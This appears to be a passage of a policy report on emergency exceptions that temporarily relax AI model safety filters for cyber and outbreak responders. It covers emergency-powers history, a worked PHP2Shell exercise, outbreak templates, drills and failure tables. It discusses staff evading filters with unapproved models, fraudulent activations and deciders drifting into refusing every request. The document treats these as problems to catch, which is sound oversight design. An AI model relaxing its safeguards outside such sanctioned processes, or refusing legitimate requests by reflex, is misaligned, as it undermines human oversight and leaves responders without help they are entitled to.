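Congress has rarely intervened. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) counts 16 resolutions to end an emergency in the act's history. One became law, ending the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023. In February 2026 the House passed another, *Relating to a national emergency by the President on February 1, 2025*, which concerned tariffs linked to drugs crossing the northern border. A Senate committee carried out the six-monthly review twice and reported the results in May and November 1980. The Congressional Research Service found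 no public record of another meeting about ending an emergency until 2005 or 2006.

One reason is that the Supreme Court in 1983 struck down this kind of termination without the president's signature. Congress now needs a two-thirds majority in both chambers to end an emergency that the president wants to keep. Under a draft bill that the Office of Representative Roy (2026) released in June, a renewal would instead fail unless Congress passed a law approving it.

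The count of emergencies in force exaggerates how often a crisis response outlasts the crisis. Nearly all of them rest on a 1977 law that lets the president impose economic sanctions only during a declared emergency, so declaring one has become a routine step in sanctions policy. Presidents have also ended more than 30 emergencies, though they replaced some with new ones on the same subject. The closest AI equivalent would be a hospital that keeps activating an exception because no tier of standing access covers its routine work.

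### Why renewal becomes routine

In November 1974, days after bombs in Birmingham killed 21 people, the British Parliament passed a temporary counter-terrorism act. Repeated renewals kept it in force until a permanent law replaced it 26 years later. According to Ní Cheallacháin's *The Normalisation of Emergency Powers*, the main debate on the original bill lasted six hours and had 42 speeches, while renewal debates lasted two hours at most and averaged 13 speeches. Members had never agreed on what the act was supposed to achieve. When violence fell, supporters concluded that the powers worked and should stay, and opponents concluded that nobody needed them any more.

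Oversight even helped the powers spread. A 1983 review found that special measures against terrorism from only one source made little sense, and recommended extending the Northern Ireland measures to international terrorism.

Later renewals were often cursory too. According to the University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses*, 13 members of the House of Commons attended the first debate on renewing control orders, which restricted terrorism suspects, and a committee spent 32 minutes on a five-year renewal of the measures that replaced the orders. Some members complained that nobody had told them how the measures had worked.

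*The Emergency That Was Never Lifted* (Wood, 2026) describes the same problem from inside a government. Wood joined the US Treasury weeks after the September 2001 attacks. The first goal of its 2002 strategy against money laundering was to measure whether such efforts worked, and Wood says this measurement problem is still largely unsolved. Presidents have nevertheless renewed the emergency order behind the sanctions every year, because letting it lapse seemed "unthinkable". The government now uses the wider set of counterterrorism powers against drug cartels and oil tankers. Truthout reported that in September 2026 President Trump renewed the main post-9/11 emergency for the 25th year in a row.

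An AI exception can avoid part of this if the decider writes down the closing condition on the first day, for example that every listed server has the fix and responders have seen no attacker activity for 72 hours. Anyone who wants a renewal must then show which part of the condition is unmet. If responders argue that they still need the model because the attacks have stopped, the decider can point out that, under the written condition, this is a reason to end the exception.

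Scholars disagree about whether expiry dates help. Lauenroth points to Section 702, a US surveillance power whose recurring expiry forced the government to defend it in public after revelations that FBI staff had misused it. Congress still renewed it in April 2024, hours after it had expired. Berman's *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions* (2013) argues that expiry dates have not led to real re-evaluation, and that they make excessive laws easier to pass because hesitant legislators expect to correct them later. A developer's executives could reason the same way and approve a broad release because it lasts only a week. When they estimate the risk, they should assume at least one renewal. Berman's evidence is about legislators, who face voters if an attack follows a lapse. Expiry should work better for a hospital's access, since few people outside the hospital will notice when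 it ends.

### Closing and reviewing the exception

Temple University's *Permanent Emergency* argues that constitutions include too little about how to return to normal. The return from an AI exception should be a task with its own deadline. The developer lists every credential, session and workspace that had emergency access and shows that none still does. The overseer then sends the test request that normal filters should block, so that the developer does not check its own work. The user lists the exploits or designs the model produced and states whether the team deleted them, passed them to a software maintainer or still needs them. The user signs the list so that a later lie is easier to punish.

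The after-action review should answer questions that can lead to a repair:

- Was the trigger met on the evidence available at the time?
- Did the restricted model solve anything that ordinary tools could not?
- Which requests fell outside the stated tasks, and who noticed?
- Should better filters or standing access cover this need next time?

Ortega would let a government agency examine the AI system after an incident and require changes from every relevant developer. The power to require changes across developers would be useful here too, because if one company's filter blocked its customers, other companies may have similar filters.

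The public summary should give the capability released, the dates, the number of renewals and the overseer's verdict. It can omit any flaw that has not yet been fixed. It can also omit the victim's name, because victims who were certain to be named publicly would go back to tools whose use is not recorded.

### Signs of drift

Activations that each look normal can together make an emergency exception permanent, so the overseer should track a few figures from year to year. The warning levels below are starting points that each scheme should adjust.

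| Sign | Warning level | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Activations per year | They rise while serious incidents do not | More organisations have joined |
| Share of activations renewed | More than half | The first period is too short |
| Share of requests unrelated to the stated crisis | More than 5% | The stated crisis was too narrow |
| Users with emergency access 30 days after expiry | Any | None, unless they have passed vetting for standing access |

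Frequent activations often mean that the ordinary procedure is too slow. Mondaq's *The Local In The Global* describes a US city council that declares an emergency at almost every session because its charter otherwise requires two readings of each measure. Repeat pesticide exemptions and the overused exceptions in Norwegian hospitals had similar causes.

The overseer can estimate the share of unrelated use by reading a random sample of requests. If a sample of 100 contains no unrelated requests, the true share is probably below 3%. The share of activations renewed is less reliable, because in a scheme with four activations a year it can go from 25% to 75% by chance. A single figure above the warning level should therefore prompt an explanation from the developer rather than automatic closure.

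The figures also don't include access that continues under another name. When a 150-day limit on emergency tariffs ran out in July 2026, the Trump administration imposed new tariffs under a different section of the same act (Richardson, 2026, *July 26, 2026*). The overseer should check whether users whose exceptions have expired are doing the same work through a pilot scheme, a partner's account or a new activation.

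### Making the exception better than the workaround

Responders will improvise a bypass if that is quicker than activating the exception. If a hospital's technician can start a downloaded model in 40 minutes and activation takes two hours, most will choose the download, so drills should time both. Responders must also know about the exception before the incident, so the printed incident plan should include the phone number and the names of the people who may activate it. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommends a government hotline whose staff can recognise AI emergencies. The same staff could direct callers to the right developer.

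Staff need not file a special report when they fall back on an approved open-weight model that their organisation has tested in advance. When they use an unapproved tool or evade a filter, they should report within a few days which request failed, what they used instead, what data they sent and what dangerous output remains. The report should go to the overseer instead of their manager. Reporting should not bring automatic punishment, or few people will do it. This approach has been tested in aviation, where pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a fine or suspension, though crimes and accidents are excluded. An AI scheme should likewise exclude deliberate attacks and concealment.

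Research on constitutions is mixed on whether stricter conditions push people to act outside the rules. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, classed 115 of 853 emergency declarations as unlawful. Declarations were more likely to be unconstitutional where a second legislative chamber had to approve them. Governments may have skipped this step, but an extra rule also creates another way to break the law. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, found that more permissive emergency provisions raised the risk of unlawful behaviour during the pandemic. Loosening the terms therefore does not guarantee that people will follow them, and making the process faster is the safer change.

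The exception is failing if eligible responders know about it and still bypass it. For example, if staff used unapproved tools in 10 of 20 serious incidents before the scheme began and in nine of 20 a year later, the scheme has made little difference. Some bypasses may go unreported, so the overseer should compare the reports with network records of model downloads and interview responders after each incident. More training will not help if responders say they never tried to activate the exception because it takes too long.

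### Independence and secrecy

Whoever reviews an activation should have had no part in approving or renewing it. Like the agency Rasser proposes, the overseer needs secure funding and fixed terms for its leaders. It also needs direct access to the logs. Wasil and colleagues propose placing government auditors inside AI companies, modelled on the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. An on-site inspector could see an alert within minutes but might grow too close to the staff, so postings should rotate.

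National security cases are harder to supervise. Lauenroth argues that courts defer to the executive in this field, legislators avoid difficult votes, presidents read their powers broadly, and secrecy keeps Congress from learning how officials use them. An expiry date does not address the courts' deference. Officials refused to release any of the 30 records on the US testing framework, which suggests that they would also withhold records on a classified AI exception.

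A reviewer with a security clearance should read the full file, and the public should at least learn that an activation took place, how long it lasted and whether the reviewer found it justified. After a year, a summary should become public unless someone outside the agency that used the model agrees to a further delay.

### Sanctions for false activation

An applicant who mistakes a hardware fault for an attack and activates the exception should face only the review. If an applicant activates it carelessly, for example by skipping the required call to a colleague, the organisation could lose its right to activate alone until its staff have retrained. Inventing an incident or using the access for commercial work should lead to exclusion, repayment of the costs and, where the law allows, prosecution.

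Penalties should also apply to officials, executives and developers. An official who presses for a release to help a political ally abuses the exception as much as a dishonest applicant does, and so does an executive who approves one to please a customer. A developer that leaves access open after the exception expires should pay a fixed sum for each day, because otherwise only the user would risk a penalty.

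### Liability for releasing or refusing

A developer could be sued whether it releases a model or refuses to. If someone misuses a released model, the owners of damaged systems may sue, while a victim who was refused may argue that help would have prevented the loss. The law should treat both decisions alike, because protecting only releases would encourage the developer to approve doubtful requests, and protecting only refusals would encourage it to turn everyone away.

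A developer should be protected from liability if it checked the applicant, decided by the deadline, recorded its reasons and monitored any use. A refusal with recorded reasons would count as good faith, but failing to respond would not. Like the PREP Act's immunity, the protection should exclude wilful misconduct. It should also exclude gross negligence, such as ignoring repeated alerts, because the developer controls the monitoring.

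A contract can settle what the developer and the user owe each other, but it cannot remove the claims of an outside company if a misused exploit damages its network. Removing those claims requires legislation, which should also create a fund to compensate outsiders for their losses. This protection from liability should end when the exception expires. A developer that forgets to close an account would then be liable in the ordinary way, which would give it a reason to check.

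## A worked exercise for a software emergency and a disease outbreak

The parts of an exception can each look sensible but still fail when tired people have to use them together. Two rehearsals can test for this, one involving a flaw in common software and the other an unfamiliar virus. The first adds an invented exception to the real PHP emergency of October 2026, while the second uses an invented outbreak.

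### The PHP flaws of October 2026

After an outside security audit in 2024, a developer working on PHP noticed that the language could misbehave when it ran out of memory. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that nobody then knew how an attacker could use this to run code, and that the proposed fixes risked breaking other software. Work on a fix stalled and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation, which oversees the language's development, later called the delay "a structural failure", according to The Standard's *PHP developers issue updates to fix vulnerabilities*.

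The security company Calif began a new audit on 30 July 2026. On 11 August it reported a way to run code on a server without logging in, and OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day. Google's security firm Wiz found another route on 24 August, and OpenAI found a further one on 18 September. These dates come from @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題*, which also reports that the investigation used Claude Mythos and Daybreak Red. Some of the people preparing the fix therefore already had standing access to restricted models. Wiz's researchers, quoted in Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026), thought that proving the flaws exploitable was at the edge of human ability and that frontier models had made it much easier.

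PHP's developers planned to publish the fixes on 22 October. On 20 October, the flaws' catalogue numbers appeared on forums and social media. According to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*, one of the people who posted them, a self-employed consultant, had heard from a contact that there was no embargo, and the contact had heard it from someone else. PHP brought the release forward by a day. Calif then mistakenly published a video of its attack working against several targets.

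On the morning of 21 October, Chainguard, a company that had received the fix in advance, published software containing it more than six hours early, which allowed attackers to study what had changed. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that reports of attacks justified the decision, but Barnes argues in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (2026) that the reports don't withstand scrutiny. That afternoon, the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) announced fixes for the four supported versions.

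Many organisations took their websites offline until they had installed the fix. French public administrations and the University of Vienna did so, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*. In Britain, 32 government services went offline, largely as a precaution (The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* cites a minister's statement for the figure). ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* also lists London's Metropolitan Police, parts of Wikipedia and the website of Australia's cyber agency, which contained the agency's advice on the flaws.

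Amazon's decoy servers had recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, but nobody had confirmed a successful one when the fixes came out. Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí* reports that by 26 October attackers had run code on decoy servers belonging to the researcher Adel Karimi. Real break-ins had already begun, although the public learned of them later. Cybernews' *China-linked hackers exploit PHP2Shell to breach US government network* reports that attackers picked out 240 vulnerable firewalls in four countries and took over 24, one of which led them into a network affiliated with the US government. TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026) dates the start of the campaign to 23 October.

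### The exception, hour by hour

Suppose a model developer, a national cyber agency and 42 defending organisations had signed an exception that summer. Twelve of the defenders are companies like those the PHP project briefs in advance, such as Linux distributors and large hosting firms. The other 30 are regional response teams that help hospitals, schools and utilities.

The first stage of the two-stage trigger drafted earlier would have lapsed long before the fix was ready. In the revised version, stage 1 opens only when the maintainers also announce an emergency release.

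The real times below come mainly from internet company Fastly's *PHP2Shell*, which combines the PHP Foundation's post-mortem with Fastly's own traffic records. Everything in the last column is invented.

| Time (UTC) | What happened | What the exception adds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 Oct, about 15:00 | The flaws' numbers leak | Nothing, since rumours don't count as evidence |
| 19:30 | PHP announces a release for the next day | PHP's maintainers tell the developer that an outsider could run code, which meets the trigger for stage 1 |
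| About 20:00 | Calif's video appears | The developer opens 36 accounts at the 12 briefed firms for analysing logs and malicious code |
| 20:30 | | Deadline for the first useful answer |
| 21 Oct, 03:59 | Fastly sees the first scanning tool named after the flaws | A hosting firm asks the model what the tool does |
| 07:41 | Chainguard publishes the fix early | The developer and the agency open a specialised model to four firms that are testing fixes for old PHP versions |
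| 14:00 | PHP releases the fixes | Nothing until an agency acts |
| Later that day; 15:00 in the exercise | CISA tells organisations to update immediately | Stage 2 begins, with 150 more accounts at the 30 regional teams |
| 20:00 | | First reports due from the 12 firms |
| 23 Oct | Attackers begin probing firewalls | Stage 1 expires at 20:00, and the 12 firms continue under stage 2 |
| 4 Nov, 15:00 | | Stage 2 expires unless someone renews it |

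Running the exercise on paper is enough to find some problems. The developer has to call back every organisation before opening its accounts, which would take one person an hour for the 12 firms at five minutes a call. Four callers would need 15 minutes for the firms and about 40 minutes for the regional teams the next day.

Opening accounts on the first evening would also have been useless to most defenders, because PHP's notice gave no technical details. Help Net Security's *A critical PHP security release is coming today* (2026) could only advise administrators to list their installations and plan for an update. Stage 1 is therefore limited to firms that already know the details. Sharing the details more widely would have been risky, since advice sent to a few infrastructure operators that night may have leaked.

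The developer could also run short of analysts. If all 42 organisations could send 1,000 requests a day, the filters flagged 5% of them and each flag took five minutes to check, the developer would need 22 analysts on eight-hour shifts. Capping the regional teams at 300 requests each would cut this to 11.

### The completed template

| Item | Terms for the software emergency |
|---|---|
| Trigger, stage 1 | The maintainers of a listed program announce an emergency release and confirm that an outsider could run code without logging in |
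| Trigger, stage 2 | The national cyber agency issues an emergency directive or tells all organisations to patch immediately, or two unrelated organisations report successful attacks |
| Deciders | The developer's duty officer for analysis; the developer and the agency together for exploit testing; a deputy for each |
| Users | 12 briefed firms with three accounts each; from stage 2, also 30 regional teams with five each |
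| Capability | A relaxed filter for logs and malicious code; a specialised model for four firms |
| Permitted tasks | Examining systems the user owns or has permission to examine; testing exploits on isolated copies only |
| Daily cap | 1,000 requests for each briefed firm, 300 for each regional team |
| First useful answer | Within 60 minutes of the trigger |
| First report | Within 24 hours of activation |
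| Expiry | 72 hours for stage 1, 14 days for stage 2 |
| Closing condition | The organisation has fixed every listed system, replaced exposed passwords and keys, and seen no attacker activity for 72 hours |
| Fallback | An approved open-weight model on the organisation's own machines |

The exercise includes the specialised model because many teams could not tell whether they were safe. PHP's *News Archive* (2026) records that PHP no longer supports versions 8.1 and older, although its security team published minimal fixes for three of them. ITPro quotes a security executive who found that version numbers were unreliable and that outside scans could flag safe servers and miss vulnerable ones. A team can get a better answer by attacking an isolated copy of its own server. Four firms could run these tests for the rest and share the results.

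The closing condition includes passwords because one variant of the attack could read them from a server's memory. Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part* points out that a fix does nothing about credentials that attackers have already taken. The condition applies to each organisation separately because an exception that had to stay open until the whole internet was safe would never close, and nobody could measure progress towards that goal. A month after the release, more than half of some 50 million exposed servers still lacked the fix, according to figures from the scanning firm Censys in Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026). Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* puts the number of exposed machines at only two to five million, depending on who is counting.

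If defenders had asked for an ad hoc waiver when PHP made its announcement, and it had taken two weeks like the one in June, it would have arrived at 19:30 on 3 November. That is 11 days after the firewall attacks began and less than 20 hours before stage 2 would have expired. The June waiver had to get round a government order, so one that needed only the developer's consent might have been quicker.

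A faster response would probably have prevented only modest harm in this case. ITPro found only a handful of confirmed break-ins three weeks after the release, and some experts thought the threat was overblown. Most of the work was finding and updating servers, which didn't require a restricted model. The exception would have mattered most to people running old versions of PHP and to owners of devices such as firewalls, where PHP runs hidden from view.

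### Where the template breaks in an outbreak

Now suppose nine patients at a provincial hospital have severe pneumonia. On day 6 a laboratory sequences a virus that nobody recognises. Two nurses fall ill, but on day 11 one of them turns out to have influenza. The first clear evidence of spread between people comes on day 24, and the government declares an emergency on day 31. The hospital wants to use a model without biology filters to interpret the virus's mutations and help look for a vaccine.

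The trigger used for the software emergency is the first part to fail when applied to the outbreak. PHP's maintainers could confirm that an attack worked by running it on a test server, but no experiment on day 6 can establish whether the virus will spread. Requiring an official declaration would delay the exception until day 31, while accepting two unrelated reports could open it by mistake if they came from hospitals using the same faulty test.

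Stronger evidence would not solve the second problem, the harm from misuse. In the earlier illustration, even a confirmed outbreak did not justify direct access to a model that can redesign viruses. Closing the hospital's account after 14 days would also not retrieve a dangerous answer the model had already given.

The work also lasts too long for a 14-day exception. Six months of vaccine research would need 12 renewals after the first 14 days, and busy officials would either approve them without reading them or interrupt the research.

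Finally, the 60-minute target is the wrong measure because a fast but incorrect answer would meet it. A network engineer can test a suggested firewall rule the same evening, but a virologist may need weeks in the laboratory to learn whether a suggested vaccine target is any good.

### The outbreak template

The remedy is the expert service described earlier, in which others run the model for the hospital. A public laboratory should run the service because its staff know more about viruses than the developer's staff and are better placed to notice a dangerous answer. The developer's staff know the model better, so one of its engineers should be on call.

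| Item | Terms for the outbreak |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A public laboratory sequences an unfamiliar virus from severely ill patients; proof of spread is unnecessary |
| Deciders | The laboratory's duty scientist opens the desk; a biosafety regulator approves each category of sensitive question |
| Users | Hospitals and laboratories send questions; only 12 desk staff hold accounts |
| Capability | A hosted model with biology filters relaxed for approved categories |
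| Permitted tasks | Improving tests, comparing sequences, choosing vaccine targets, assessing mutations found in patients |
| Excluded tasks | Designing changes that increase spread, severity or escape from immunity |
| Release of answers | A second scientist reads every sensitive answer and removes detail the hospital does not need |
| First useful answer | Four hours for an urgent question about patients; two days for a sensitive one |
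| First report | Within 24 hours of activation, then a weekly account of how the evidence has changed |
| Expiry | 30 days, with one renewal of 30 days |
| Longer work | Each project applies for standing access in its first week |
| Closing condition | The sequence proves to be an error, or standing access covers the remaining work |

Little can leak from the desk, so its activation threshold is low and it can open on day 6. It would stay open after the nurse's influenza result, but would close if the sequence were proven to come from a contaminated sample. Projects that last for months have 60 days to pass ordinary vetting, so the desk does not need to be renewed a dozen times.

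Requiring staff to run and check each question can create a queue. Twelve staff working eight hours a day provide 96 hours. If each question takes 40 minutes to run and 20 minutes for a second person to read, the desk can answer 96 questions a day. If sixty hospitals each sent three questions a day, the desk would receive 180 and the backlog would grow by 84 daily. If half of these are routine questions that an ordinary model will answer, only 90 remain and the desk can keep up. Staff should therefore sort questions before anyone runs them.

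### Could the UK's AI Biosecurity Lab run the desk?

In October 2026 the British government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab, which already has some of what the desk needs. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), it will be an independent non-profit with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies have promised trusted access to their models, and Anthropic has also promised dedicated technical support. Google DeepMind "will look to provide" access. The lab's partners include the UK Health Security Agency, and it will work with the medicines regulator to prepare for health emergencies.

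The lab will first work on detecting biological threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. The announcement does not mention answering hospitals' questions during an outbreak, and it gives no director, site or opening date. TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million* noted two days later that further details had yet to emerge. As announced, the lab is a research organisation, and an on-call night desk would compete with its research for staff.

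The lab could take on the role if three conditions were met. The developers would have to agree that their trusted access covers emergency questions from outsiders, and that the lab may pass on the answers. The Health Security Agency would have to decide which hospitals' questions come first. The lab would also need a duty rota of scientists who had practised with the models.

The organisation should not oversee its own desk or the developers. Two companies account for up to two thirds of its announced backing, mostly in credits for their own products, so it would have reason to avoid embarrassing them. A biosafety regulator could take on that oversight instead.

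If the lab opens late or declines the role, the Health Security Agency could run the desk itself. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report* describes investment in a network of national biosecurity centres. These might house the desk, but they would still need their own agreements with the developers.

### How to rehearse

Capability-based planning, which Mengesha and colleagues applied to AI crises in 2026, starts from what responders must be able to do in many crises, instead of preparing for one predicted event. Both templates require people to confirm evidence, reach a decision-maker, grant access, get a correct answer, notice misuse and end access. A separate drill can test each ability. A full exercise once or twice a year can then combine them in a scenario the participants have not seen, so that they don't just memorise the PHP timeline.

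**Activation.** The overseer phones a member organisation without warning, preferably at night or on a holiday, and gives it a prepared problem, such as searching a log of 5,000 events for the one stolen key an intruder used. The clock starts with the organisation's request and stops only when its staff name the right key. The overseer should record the minutes spent on the call-back, the decision, the login and the work itself, to identify which step needs fixing. For the outbreak desk, the test questions should come from past outbreaks, where the answers are now known.

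The national agency needs to know about the drill in advance so that nobody raises a real alarm. Participants should have a code word to confirm with the overseer that a call is a drill, because a thief could also claim to be running one.

**False alarms.** The deciders receive a mix of genuine, mistaken and fraudulent requests. The mistaken ones can be modelled on the PHP case, in which defenders shared two supposed signs of the attack. Fastly checked both for an hour and found that 98.6% of the matches for one and 99.9% for the other came from an older, unrelated attack. An outbreak drill could release evidence day by day and withdraw one positive test to see whether the deciders change their minds.

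The overseer should count wrongful refusals as well as wrongful approvals, or the deciders will learn to refuse everything. A clean record in a few tests is weak evidence, because if ten fraudulent requests all fail, the true success rate of such requests could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. It takes 59 failures in a row to show the rate is below 5%, so several schemes should pool their results.

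**Secrecy.** The consultant who posted the PHP numbers had heard the news without being told it was under embargo. In a drill, organisers can send a harmless message through the same chain of contacts, then ask the last person what they may repeat and to whom. The security industry marks these limits with colour labels, known as the Traffic Light Protocol, but the labels help only if each person passes them on.

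Australia's agency took down the site that carried its advice. At least one drill a year should therefore run without the agency's website or the victim's email, using only printed plans and outside telephones.

The overseer repeats the earlier test of closing access, this time measuring how many minutes an open session and an old key keep working afterwards. It should also check that the users' ordinary accounts still work, so that closing the exception doesn't lock defenders out of the tools they had before.

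### Common failures

| Failure | How it shows in a drill | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can reach the decider | The night call goes unanswered for ten minutes | Add a deputy on a different phone network |
| Dormant accounts have decayed | Activation succeeds but users cannot log in, because staff have left or security keys are missing | Test logins every month |
| The wrong layer opens | Users log in but the model still refuses the test request | Check account settings, then ask the developer which layer refused |
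| Deciders trust urgency | A fraudulent request from a stolen account succeeds | Require the call-back and an outside case number |
| Deciders become too cautious | They refuse a genuine request soon after a false alarm | Review refusals as strictly as approvals |
| Monitoring falls behind | Nobody notices a planted request outside the scope for several hours | Lower the caps or add analysts |
| The desk's second reader stops reading | A planted dangerous detail reaches the hospital | Rotate readers and shorten shifts |
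| Access outlasts the exception | An old session still answers | Make every credential expire automatically |
| Responders avoid the exception | The team starts an unapproved model before requesting activation | Ask why, and remove the slowest step |

After each repair, the overseer should repeat the drill with different people on duty. If the drill succeeds only when one experienced engineer is there, the organisation has not fixed the fault.
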